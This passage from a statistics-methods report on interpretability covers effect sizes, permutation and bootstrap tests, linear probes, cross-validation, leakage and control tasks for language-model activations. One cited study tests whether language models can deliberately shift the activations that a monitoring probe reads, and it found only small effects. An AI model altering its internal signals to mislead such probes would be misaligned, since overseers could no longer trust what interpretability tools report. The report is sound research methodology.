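They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each candidate feature into texts without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded. For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples, such as texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature passed all their tests. The features with a high d did distinguish the two sets of texts, but the difference could come from words like "wait" and "therefore", which are more common in reasoning texts.

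Ma and colleagues also used Cohen's thresholds, calling a feature token-driven if the inserted words changed its activation by a d of at least 0.8. They inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest result, which makes that label somewhat more likely. The counterexamples are better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of threshold.

Features of this kind can also have very large values of d. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a mean d of 5.11 for "specialist" features in GPT-2 Small and 7.22 in the much larger Gemma 2 9B. Such values are less surprising if a feature is 0 on most texts. For example, if a feature is 0 on every text outside its category and averages 4 inside it, with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled standard deviation is 0.71 and d is 5.7. Dividing by the standard deviation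 inside the category would give 4, and Glass's delta would be infinite. The assumption of similar standard deviations fails here, so the exact value of d doesn't mean much.

The post also shows that d and cosine similarity can suggest different conclusions. The specialist features mostly tracked a text's surface form, such as whether a piece of mathematics used symbols or words. But the full lists of feature values were more alike for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics, with mean cosines of 0.503 and 0.137 in GPT-2 Small. The values of d alone would have suggested that these models organise text mainly by form.

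### 3,160 pairs from 80 statements

Reviews of experiments usually attach a standard error to d. *How do changes in flow magnitude due to hydropower operations affect fish*, for instance, gives its square as

$$\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1n_2}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}$$

With 1,560 and 1,600 pairs and a d of 1.0, the standard error is 0.038, which implies a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.07. This interval seems too narrow, given that all the pairs come from only 80 sentences.

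The formula assumes independent observations, but the cosines are not independent because each statement belongs to 79 pairs. If "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" is an especially clear case for the model, that affects all 79 of its cosines. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) make the same point about brain data, where each new image adds a whole row of dissimilarities.

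How much this matters depends on how the statements differ. Suppose the label shows more strongly in some statements than in others, so that within each category the standard deviation of the projections on the true-false direction equals the distance from the category mean to the midpoint between the two means. A threshold at the midpoint would classify 84% of statements correctly, an ordinary result for a probe. The gap then depends on the square of an average over 80 statements, and its relative standard error is about 22%. The standard error of d becomes about 0.23, six times the formula's value, and the interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.45.

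Writing more statements also reduces the error less than the formula implies. With 160 statements there would be 12,720 pairs, about four times as many, so the formula's standard error would halve, but the part of the error that comes from differences between statements would shrink only by a factor of 1.4.

If the label has no effect, the spread of chance gaps is close to what the formula predicts, but large gaps are much more common than under a normal curve. In the extreme case, where all the variation lies along one direction, chance produces a gap more than three standard errors above zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a normal curve.

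### Shuffling labels and resampling statements

Both problems have the same solution, which is to treat the statement as the unit. To find out whether a gap this large could arise by chance, a researcher can use a permutation test:

1. Compute the table of cosines once, and the gap with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the 80 labels among the statements, leaving the table as it is. In the example she should shuffle separately within geography and arithmetic, so that each topic still has 20 "true" and 20 "false" statements.
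3. Sort the pairs again into same-label and mixed pairs according to the shuffled labels, and recompute the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value.

This works because every shuffle keeps the same cosines and the dependence among them. Shuffling the 3,160 "same" and "mixed" tags directly would destroy that dependence and bring back the original problem. The shuffling must also fit how she wrote the statements. If she made each false statement by changing one word of a true one, she should swap labels only within those matched pairs.

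Wu, Zhao and Chen shuffled the lineage labels of their 32 models in this way. The real gap was 10.2 standard deviations above the average shuffled gap, and none of the 10,000 shuffles matched it. They report the d of 1.81 only as a description and draw no inference from its standard error. They also recomputed the AUC leaving out each model in turn. It stayed between 0.844 and 0.883, so no single model was responsible for the result.

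*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* uses a closely related test, the Mantel test, which shuffles the rows and columns of a similarity table together. It runs 10,000 shuffles for each layer and corrects for testing many layers. Searching all the layers for the largest d requires a similar correction, for the same reason that searching through neurons does.

The permutation test doesn't provide an interval for d. For that, she can resample the statements, a method known as the bootstrap:

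1. Draw 40 true statements at random from the 40 she has, putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for the false ones, again keeping the topics balanced.
2. Build the table of cosines for the 80 statements drawn.
3. Leave out every pair that consists of two copies of the same statement.
4. Compute the gap, the standard deviations and d.
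5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of d.

If she draws without regard to topic, about 39 of the 1,560 same-label pairs in each round will be a statement paired with a copy of itself, with a cosine of 1. Including these pairs would overstate the gap by a fifth, as including the table's diagonal does, but it would increase the standard deviation by more than that, so d would fall to about 0.9. Schütt and colleagues also exclude them, and found in simulations that the procedure gives a good estimate of how much results vary with a new set of images.

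The resulting interval applies to other statements of the same kind in the same model. If she has run the statements through several models and wants to generalise to other models too, she has to resample both statements and models. Schütt and colleagues show that the obvious way to do this counts the noise three times and makes the interval too wide. To correct for this, they add the variance from resampling statements alone to the variance from resampling subjects (here, models) alone, double the sum, and subtract the variance from resampling both.

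### Significance and size

A small p-value from the permutation test means that the labels and the activations are related somehow, but not that the relation is strong. The size of d depends mostly on the activations and the choice of statements, while the p-value also depends on the number of statements. With enough statements, a d of 0.05 will be significant. If each category has only four statements and the d between their scores is 1.0, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

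Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) found significant but small effects in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, which tested whether language models can change their own activations on purpose. A model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score that a linear probe calculated from its activations. If the model could control its activations, the probe's output should have ended higher when high outputs earned high scores than when low outputs earned high scores.

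Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests across four models, three datasets and five layers, half of them on the probe's output and half on what the model reported about the sentence. After correction for multiple testing, 45 were significant. But all the effect sizes were below 0.5, and they concluded that the models showed no reliable control. With 256 sentences measured under both conditions, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences gives a t-statistic of 3.2, so it isn't surprising that small shifts reached significance.

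P-values are no better for comparing two models or layers. The LessWrong post reports p below 0.0001 for topic in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma, although the gaps were 0.37 and 0.13. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles can't return a p-value below about 0.0001, so very different effects can get the same one. To compare the effects, a reader needs each gap, both standard deviations and an interval from resampling the texts.

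## Training a linear probe and cross-validating it

The researcher can compute a probe's accuracy on 80 activations in a few lines of code, but getting an accuracy that would hold up on new statements takes more care. How she splits her statements and what she lets the test statements influence matter more than the type of probe.

### Three ways to find the weights

A linear probe computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ for an activation $x$. Probes differ in the method used to set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

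The simplest probe uses the difference of means and has no hyperparameters to tune. Its weights are $\mu_T-\mu_F$, where $\mu_T$ is the mean activation over the true training statements and $\mu_F$ is the mean over the false ones. The boundary lies halfway between the two means, so the probe assigns a new statement to whichever mean is nearer.

Linear discriminant analysis also takes into account how much the activations vary within each category. Its weights are

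$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_F)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own category mean. With equally common categories, the boundary again passes through the midpoint. Suppose an activation held only two unrelated numbers, and that true and false statements differed by 1 on average in both. If the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.5, the difference of means weights them equally and gets about 63% of new statements right. The discriminant gives the second number 36 times the weight of the first and gets 84% right.

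With real activations, the covariance matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and 64 training statements are too few to determine it. The matrix estimated from them has no inverse, so the researcher must first reduce the number of dimensions or add a constant to the matrix's diagonal.

Logistic regression doesn't go through means at all. It turns the score into a probability and looks for the weights that make the training labels most probable. Writing $y_i$ as 1 for true and -1 for false, the regularised version minimises

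$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The second term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps them from growing without limit. Without it, there is often no solution. If some boundary splits the training statements perfectly, doubling all its weights makes every label even more probable, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues.

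The regularisation strength $\lambda$ also affects the direction of the boundary. With a tiny $\lambda$, the probe depends mostly on the few training statements nearest the boundary. As $\lambda$ grows, all the statements count about equally, and with balanced categories the weights point along the difference of means. The discriminant does the same when the constant on the diagonal is large. So one can see the difference of means as the heavily regularised extreme of both other methods, and in practice one has to decide how much less to regularise.

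In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these options on six language models and six datasets. They picked the best layer on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Logistic regression averaged 86.6% accuracy with $\lambda$ tuned for each layer and 83.6% with a preset $\lambda$, while the difference of means averaged 82.7%. The choice hardly mattered on easy datasets such as Cities, where all three methods scored above 97% in every model. For hate speech in Qwen2.5-32B, logistic regression scored 75.9% with a tuned $\lambda$ but 68.3% with the preset one, below the 70.2% for the difference of means.

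The difference of means did better on another criterion, the stability of the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues retrained each probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data, and computed the cosines between the resulting directions. The median cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.99 for the difference of means, 0.90 for tuned logistic regression and 0.81 for logistic regression with the preset penalty. These values overstate the stability of all the methods, since any two of the reduced training sets share about 80% of their items. But the ranking makes sense, because an average over all the statements changes little when some are removed.

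Two probes can point in different directions and be almost equally accurate. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a language model's failures on medical questions into three kinds. Trained probe weights and simpler contrastive vectors had clearly different geometry, yet they classified 51.2% and 51.5% of the failures correctly, compared with 34.6% for a random control. A probe's accuracy is evidence that its direction helps separate the classes, but it doesn't establish which direction the model itself uses.

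### Why training accuracy is uninformative

As with data piling, a probe trained on all 80 statements can classify every one of them correctly even if the researcher assigned the labels by flipping a coin.

How many statements it would take to prevent this follows from a counting result that Cover published in 1965 and that Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, restates. Take $N$ points in general position, which means that they have no accidental alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of ways to label them that a flat boundary can reproduce is

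$$C(N,n)=2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions for a boundary through the origin. A probe's constant works like one extra dimension, so $n$ is 4,097 in the example.

We can check the formula by hand for four points at the corners of a square. A line in the plane has two weights and a constant, so $n$ is 3 and the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ separable labellings out of 16. The other two give opposite corners the same colour and adjacent corners different colours, and no straight line can separate those.

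When $N \le n$, the sum includes every term and equals $2^N$, the total number of labellings. With 80 statements, a probe can therefore perfectly fit all of the roughly $10^{24}$ possible labellings. The share of labellings it can fit is exactly half at $N=2n$ and falls quickly beyond that, so the researcher would need more than 8,000 statements before a perfect fit to random labels became unlikely.

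Alternatively, she could reduce the activations to the 20 directions along which they vary most. A linear boundary could then reproduce only about 1 in 150,000 random labellings of the 80 statements, so a perfect fit would be evidence that the activations are related to the labels. She would still want to test the probe on other statements.

Gao and colleagues checked how often perfect fits occur with real labels. For each combination of six datasets and 28 layers, they trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier, with very weak regularisation. They counted the layer as separable for that dataset if the classifier made no training errors, which happened in 152 of 168 cases. They call this a diagnostic rather than proof because the training procedure often produced a warning that it hadn't finished. Some of the other 16 cases may therefore be separable too.

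Their results on Common-Claim show that separating the training data is weak evidence that a probe will do well on new items. The training data were separable at 24 of the 28 layers, but their best probe scored only 72% to 75% on test items, depending on the model.

### Five folds, step by step

With scaling and the choice of $\lambda$ included, five-fold cross-validation of the 80 invented statements goes like this:

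1. Deal the statements into five folds of 16. Each fold gets four true and four false statements about geography, and the same for arithmetic.
2. Set the first fold aside. From the other 64 statements, compute the mean and standard deviation of each of the 4,096 numbers, and use them to put all 80 activations on a common scale.
3. Choose $\lambda$ using only the 64 statements, for example by splitting them again.
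4. Train the probe on the 64 and record its predictions for the 16.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other folds set aside.
6. Count the correct predictions among all 80.

If 72 of the 80 predictions are correct, the cross-validated accuracy is 90%. This figure describes the training procedure rather than any one probe, because five slightly different probes made 16 predictions each. A researcher who needs a single probe for later use trains it on all 80 statements and reports 90% as an estimate of its accuracy. The estimate is probably slightly low, because each of the five probes was trained on only 64 statements.

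### How many folds

With ten folds, each probe trains on 72 statements, compared with 64 for five folds. With 80 folds, a method known as leave-one-out, each trains on 79. The main argument for more folds is that training on more data brings these probes closer to the final one. The extra computing time is rarely a problem for linear probes on 80 statements.

But leave-one-out can push a classifier's accuracy far below chance. This happens if there are 40 true and 40 false statements and the classifier always predicts the more common training label. Removing a true statement leaves 39 true and 40 false, so it predicts "false" and is wrong. Removing a false statement makes it predict "true", which is also wrong. Its accuracy is 0%, when chance is 50%. With five balanced folds, the training labels stay balanced, so this can't happen.

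Leave-one-out also doesn't make a small sample more informative. Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, describe an experiment with gene measurements from 295 breast cancer patients. In each of 10,000 rounds, a linear discriminant was trained on 50 of the patients and its error was estimated by leave-one-out. Its error on the other 245 patients closely approximated its true error. The leave-one-out estimates varied widely and were almost unrelated to the true errors, so an unusually low estimate gave little reason to think that the classifier was unusually good.

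Such estimates are useful for the purposes of this report, although Dougherty and Dalton call them worthless. Classifiers trained on different samples of 50 from the same patients probably have fairly similar true errors, so an estimate has little variation to track. The estimate can still distinguish a layer with a true accuracy of 90% from one with 55%, but not from one with 86%.

Five or ten folds are a reasonable default. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the accuracies makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

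### What the test statements may influence

A test statement should have no effect on the probe that predicts its label. Researchers break this rule in several ways, some much worse than others.

Scaling is the mildest case. If the researcher computes the means and standard deviations from all 80 statements, the test statements slightly affect the scale of the training data. The harm is usually small because scaling doesn't use the labels, but it is just as easy to compute both from the training data alone, as Gao and colleagues do. Subtracting the average of the two category means, which helps when the categories differ in size, does use the labels, so it should definitely be done inside the fold.

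Using the statements' labels to select features is far worse. If she picks the 100 neurons with the largest Cohen's d over all 80 statements and then cross-validates a probe on them, the inflation in those values of d carries over to the probe's accuracy.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much accuracy is inflated when features are selected before cross-validation. They generated random noise with 50 features per item and gave the items meaningless labels, so an unbiased method should score about 50%. When they selected the more promising features and tuned the classifier's settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still visibly too high with 1,000 items. They call this procedure "K-fold cross-validation", but ordinary K-fold cross-validation repeats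 the selection in each fold.

Selecting features on all the data, while tuning only on the training data, inflated accuracy at every sample size. Doing the reverse had a small effect for one nonlinear classifier, whose accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes, and almost no effect for logistic regression. So a probe result may still be sound if $\lambda$ was chosen a little carelessly, but probably isn't if the neurons were selected on the full dataset.

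### Near-copies and matched pairs

Random folds also overestimate accuracy when statements are too similar. Suppose the 80 statements included both "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" and "Kenya's capital is Nairobi". If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can get the second right because its activation is close to the first's. In the extreme case, the same item is in both sets. In another demonstration, Vabalas and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on ten items of pure noise and tested it on two of them. Its accuracy averaged 81% over 1,000 runs, compared with 50% when they left those two out of training.

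The remedy is to assign statements to folds in groups. All statements about Kenya's capital go into the same fold, as do all statements that share a template or source. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how language models use their written reasoning, splits 2,000 items this way, keeping all versions of a question in the same fold.

How samples should be grouped into folds depends on the claim. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) combined 100 user queries with 19 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to get 1,900 samples. Its probes predicted which of five categories the system prompt belonged to, with a mean accuracy of 97.8%. If folds are drawn at random, all 19 prompts appear in both the training and test data, and a probe can succeed by learning the category of each individual prompt. That would support the claim that the activations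 distinguish these 19 texts. Testing a claim about categories requires holding out all the samples that share a prompt, which leaves 19 independent items rather than 1,900, and about three prompts per category for training.

Grouping related examples doesn't always lower a probe's accuracy. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis of CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims, with all claims about the same subject in the same part of the split. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8% for the tuned logistic probe and from 82.3% to 85.8% for a nonlinear probe called xRFM.

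A likely explanation is that claims about one subject often have opposite labels. If "Seven times eight is fifty-six" is in the training set and "Seven times eight is fifty-four" is in the test set, the test statement's nearest training example has the opposite label, which pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. This would plausibly hurt a nonlinear probe more, because it can adapt to individual neighbours. With Cities, grouping made practically no difference to the logistic probe.

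A researcher who creates false statements by changing one word of true ones should group the split so that each true statement stays with its false version. A random split would probably underestimate the probe's accuracy. It can also make comparisons between probes unreliable. On CounterFact, the logistic probe's lead of almost two points over xRFM disappeared once the split was grouped.

### Picking the best of 32 layers

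Most researchers run the probe at every layer and report the best result. For a model with 32 layers, this means reporting the largest of 32 noisy accuracy estimates.

Suppose the activations contain no usable information about truth, so each layer's accuracy is like the share of heads in 80 coin flips. A single layer's accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, but the best of 32 independent layers would average about 62%. If every layer instead had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would average about 89%. The researcher might then report that truth is most decodable at layer 19, even though all the layers are equally good.

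Real layers are not independent, since each computes its activations from the previous layer's. If 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the two averages would be about 58% and 86%, so the inflation would be smaller but not negligible.

Nested cross-validation avoids it by making the choice of layer part of the training:

1. Set aside the outer fold of 16 statements.
2. Split the other 64 into four inner folds of 16. Cross-validate a probe on them at each of the 32 layers.
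3. Pick the layer with the highest inner accuracy and train a new probe there on all 64 statements.
4. Test that probe once on the 16 statements set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and count the correct predictions.

This requires 645 probes with a fixed $\lambda$, or ten times as many if she also chooses among ten values of $\lambda$. The inner accuracy of the chosen layer is inflated, but she doesn't report it. She didn't use the 16 outer statements to make the choice, so the procedure's accuracy on meaningless labels averages 50% however many layers it searches.

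Simulations by Vabalas and colleagues support this, though they tested the selection of features and settings, not layers. With both choices nested, average accuracy on noise did not differ significantly from 50% at nearly all sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. A single split into training and test data did equally well. When the two categories were given a real difference, nested accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77%, as expected of a classifier that learns more from more data. Selecting on all the data often gave 100% accuracy with fewer than 60 items.

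The selected layer may differ across the five outer folds. This usually means that several layers perform about equally well, so the claim that "truth is represented at layer 19" would be too strong. A plot of ordinary cross-validated accuracy against layer is fine, as long as its highest point isn't reported as the main result.

Choosing the layer in advance, or on a separate set of statements, takes less computation. Gao and colleagues used about 64% of their data for training, 16% for choosing the layer and $\lambda$, and 20% for testing. With 80 statements, that split would leave only 16 for testing. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates accuracy less when the dataset is large. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports 86.2% accuracy on one task at the best of 42 layers. If the task's 2,000 items were independent, the search over layers would account for less than two percentage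 points of that accuracy.

### How uncertain is 90%?

If the 80 predictions were independent, a simple formula known as the Wilson interval would give the uncertainty. For a share $p$ correct out of $n$, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 72 out of 80, the interval runs from 81% to 95%. It isn't symmetric around 90%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

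This interval is approximate and probably somewhat too narrow, because the predictions aren't quite independent: those for statements from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. If the 80 statements came from 20 templates with four statements each, and correctness correlated at 0.3 within a template, they would give about as much information as 42 independent statements, and the interval would run from 77% to 96%.

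Many papers report the spread across folds instead. Suppose a probe classifies 15, 14, 15, 13 and 15 examples correctly in five folds of 16. The standard deviation of the five accuracies is 5.6 points. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.4 from the binomial formula. Some papers print the standard deviation after the ± sign and others print the standard error, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

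The fold-based standard error tends to be too small because the folds aren't separate experiments. Any two of the five training sets have 48 of their 64 statements in common, so if those statements happen to produce a good boundary, all five folds benefit. The spread between folds can't reveal an advantage that they all have. If $\rho$ is the correlation between fold accuracies and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the variance of the average is

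$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5}(1+4\rho)$$

while the calculation from the spread gives $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/5$ on average. With a correlation of only 0.2, the true standard error is 1.5 times the reported one. And a single run of cross-validation gives no way to estimate $\rho$.

Repeating the split with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the split. Averaging over more seeds can make the uncertainty from the split as small as one likes, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having written only 80 statements.

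For a truly separate test set of $m$ items, Dougherty and Dalton quote a bound of $1/\sqrt{4m}$ on the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate, which holds for any data. The bound is 12.5 percentage points for one fold of 16 items and 5.6 points for 80 separate test statements. Reducing it to 2 points requires 625 statements.

These errors may partly explain a pattern in published results. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and reported accuracy fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of -0.70 on a logarithmic scale, even though more data should improve a classifier. Their simulations show that leakage would produce this pattern, but small studies without leakage would also produce it if researchers mostly published the ones with high accuracy.

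To compare two layers, the researcher should look at the statements that only one layer's probe classified correctly, not at whether the layers' intervals overlap, because both probes were tested on the same statements. If one probe classifies 72 statements correctly and the other 66, and their answers differ on ten, the first was right on eight of those and the second on two. Ten flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the six-statement difference is weak evidence that the first layer is better.

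### A study with 215 prompts in 16 categories

The same calculations help with judging Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. The paper examines at which layers a task's category becomes linearly decodable. Bouwens trained 128 probes on four language models, an average of 32 per model, using 215 prompts from 16 categories such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning. Some categories became decodable in earlier layers than others, and in Mistral-7B accuracy dropped towards the final layers.

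The abstract doesn't state the accuracies or how Bouwens split the prompts, including whether prompts written from the same template stayed together. The size of the dataset limits what any split can show.

Training accuracy would be useless here too, since 215 prompts are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in models of this size. With five folds, each probe would train on 172 prompts, about 11 per category, and each test fold would have two or three prompts per category. An overall accuracy of 80% would have a confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. That is enough to show that a layer carries information about the categories, since guessing among 16 equally common categories would be right about 6% of the time.

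The claims about individual categories rest on much less data, about 13 prompts per category. If a probe classified ten of 13 prompts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 50% to 92%. The first layer at which a category passes some threshold could easily shift by several layers if Bouwens had written 13 different prompts.

Bouwens acknowledges that, with 16 categories, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two models' orderings only if the correlation is about 0.65 or higher, and so describes early, middle and late phases instead of exact ranks. The ordering also depends on preprocessing. Bouwens standardised the activations by default. The ordering of categories correlated with this default ordering at only 0.287 without any scaling, and at 0.101 after rescaling each activation to the same length.

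Those two correlations are more worrying than the small sample, because they come from the same prompts in the same models. If the order in which categories emerge were a stable property of the networks, a change of units shouldn't scramble it. Grouping the layers into three phases helps if most categories only swap places with their neighbours. But with a correlation of 0.101, some categories have probably moved further, so the split into early and late categories would need its own check under all three kinds of preprocessing.

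## Checking what else could explain a high accuracy

Suppose the probe in the invented example labels 72 of the 80 statements correctly under cross-validation. This could be luck, or the probe could have memorised something other than truth. The false statements might differ from the true ones in wording, or even an untrained network might preserve enough of the text for a probe to label the statements correctly. A separate comparison can estimate how much accuracy each explanation could produce on its own.

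### Luck

A probe that guesses gets 47 or more of the 80 statements right about 7% of the time, and 48 or more just under 5% of the time. So 48 correct answers, or 60%, is the lowest score significantly above chance at the 5% level. A guessing probe would get 72 or more right less than once in a trillion attempts.

When categories are unequal in size, a probe can score above 50% by always giving the more common answer. With 60 true and 20 false statements, always answering "true" scores 75%, and a probe would need about 67 correct answers for chance to be an unlikely explanation of its higher score. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes on the language model GPT-2 to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Logistic regression scored 81.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and 78.3% for always giving the more common answer. Under balanced accuracy,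 the average of the accuracies on each category, always giving the same answer scores 50%.

The calculation for 48 out of 80 treats the predictions as independent, though they aren't quite independent, and ignores any search over layers. A permutation test accounts for both problems. It works like the one for the similarity gap, except that the researcher can't reuse one table of cosines. After each shuffle, she has to rerun the whole cross-validation, including scaling, choosing $\lambda$ and the layer, and training the probes.

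Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured the effect of skipping this refitting. In simulations with no real effect, resampling the items while keeping the fitted probe produced false positives in up to 8.7% of runs, above the intended 5%. A permutation test that refitted the probe produced them in 2% to 2.5% of runs.

Refitting thousands of probes can take hours, but Braun avoids most of the computation by using ridge regression, which fits the labels 1 and -1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is fixed in advance, the held-out predictions are $\Pi y$, where $y$ is the list of labels and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the folds. The researcher computes $\Pi$ once per layer, and each shuffle of the labels then takes one multiplication. With 2,000 items, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, while refitting each time would have taken an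 estimated 1.9 hours.

As with the similarity gap, a small p-value doesn't mean a strong effect. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, labelled 636 sentences with seven states of mind and trained probes on five models' representations of them. None of the scores from 200 shuffles matched the real one for any model, so all five p-values were 1/201, or 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow. But the probes' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed items and false alarms, were only between 0.568 and 0.715. A classifier using only word counts scored 0.421 and would almost certainly have had the same p-value.

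### Memorisation by the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in English text from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Since "the" has the same part of speech nearly everywhere, a probe could identify the word and output the label it learned in training, even if ELMo represented nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same work, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

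The control task gives every distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones, chosen at roughly their real frequencies. If "the" gets the tag "plural noun", it keeps that tag in both the training and the test data. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can beat chance only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

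| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Switching from the linear probe to the large neural network added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the small gain may well come from memorisation. But even the linear probe memorised a lot on the control task. The control task measures how much the probe can memorise, and the probe may not have needed to memorise on the real task. So its selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of its accuracy came from information in ELMo's representations and the rest from memorisation.

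Selectivity can also change how one interprets a comparison of layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

### Why shuffled labels on unique prompts test something else

The control task works because many words appear in both the training and test data. A probe can learn the random tag for "the" in training and use it in testing, so control accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also appear in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still uses this design. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

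The difference matters for the 80 statements because each occurs only once. If the researcher labels them at random, a probe can learn nothing about the test labels from the training statements, so its accuracy will average 50% however many labels it can memorise.

Shuffled labels are still a good check on the evaluation procedure. If a probe trained on them scored reliably above chance, that would mean information about the test labels had leaked into training. According to Braun, this usually happens through the scaling or the construction of the folds. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe for ten emotions on shuffled labels and got an accuracy of 10.6%, compared with 10% for guessing, so there was no sign of a leak.

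*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar check. Its probe combined activations from many tokens and predicted a reasoning model's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe. The same probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that the probe was reading out information rather than doing extra computation. But a probe that worked out some of the answers itself would also have done no better than chance on random labels, because no amount of computation can predict a random label for a new question.

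A researcher building a real control task has to find something that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an activation's position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting the activation will recover the right answer. Activations from early positions do so more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. In another, a probe can succeed only by predicting each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity on that second control. Their AUC was higher on the real task than on the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't explain all of the probes' success.

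The 40 geography statements in the invented example might cover ten countries, with four statements each. If the researcher gave each country a random label and drew the folds at random, a probe could learn the labels by recognising the countries. Grouping the folds by country would prevent this and bring the accuracy back to 50%.

### What control accuracy depends on

Selectivity is easiest to interpret if control accuracy measures only the probe's ability to memorise. Li and colleagues tested this by running the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters. If the control measured only the probe, accuracy would have been about the same on both models, but it fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the random copy for a neural network probe, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression.

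A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if it can tell the words apart, and some activations make that easier than others. A layer that obscures word identity will make any probe look selective. This weakens selectivity as a measure of a probe's quality, especially for comparing probes on different models. It matters less for the comparison of ELMo's layers, since Hewitt and Liang explained that difference by word identity. Comparing two probes on the same activations is also safer.

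Li and colleagues found a sharper conflict with their own method, which adapts GPT-2 to answer the probing question directly. On the random copy, it scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that the method learned little by itself. But on the trained model, its control accuracy was 74.5%, the highest of the three methods, so its selectivity was the worst. The two controls can rank the same methods in opposite orders, so a paper that reports only one gives incomplete evidence.

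### Surface cues

A probe may be detecting real differences between the two categories that have little to do with the claim. For instance, false statements might be longer or use different words. A surface baseline estimates how accurately a classifier that sees only the text could separate the categories using such cues.

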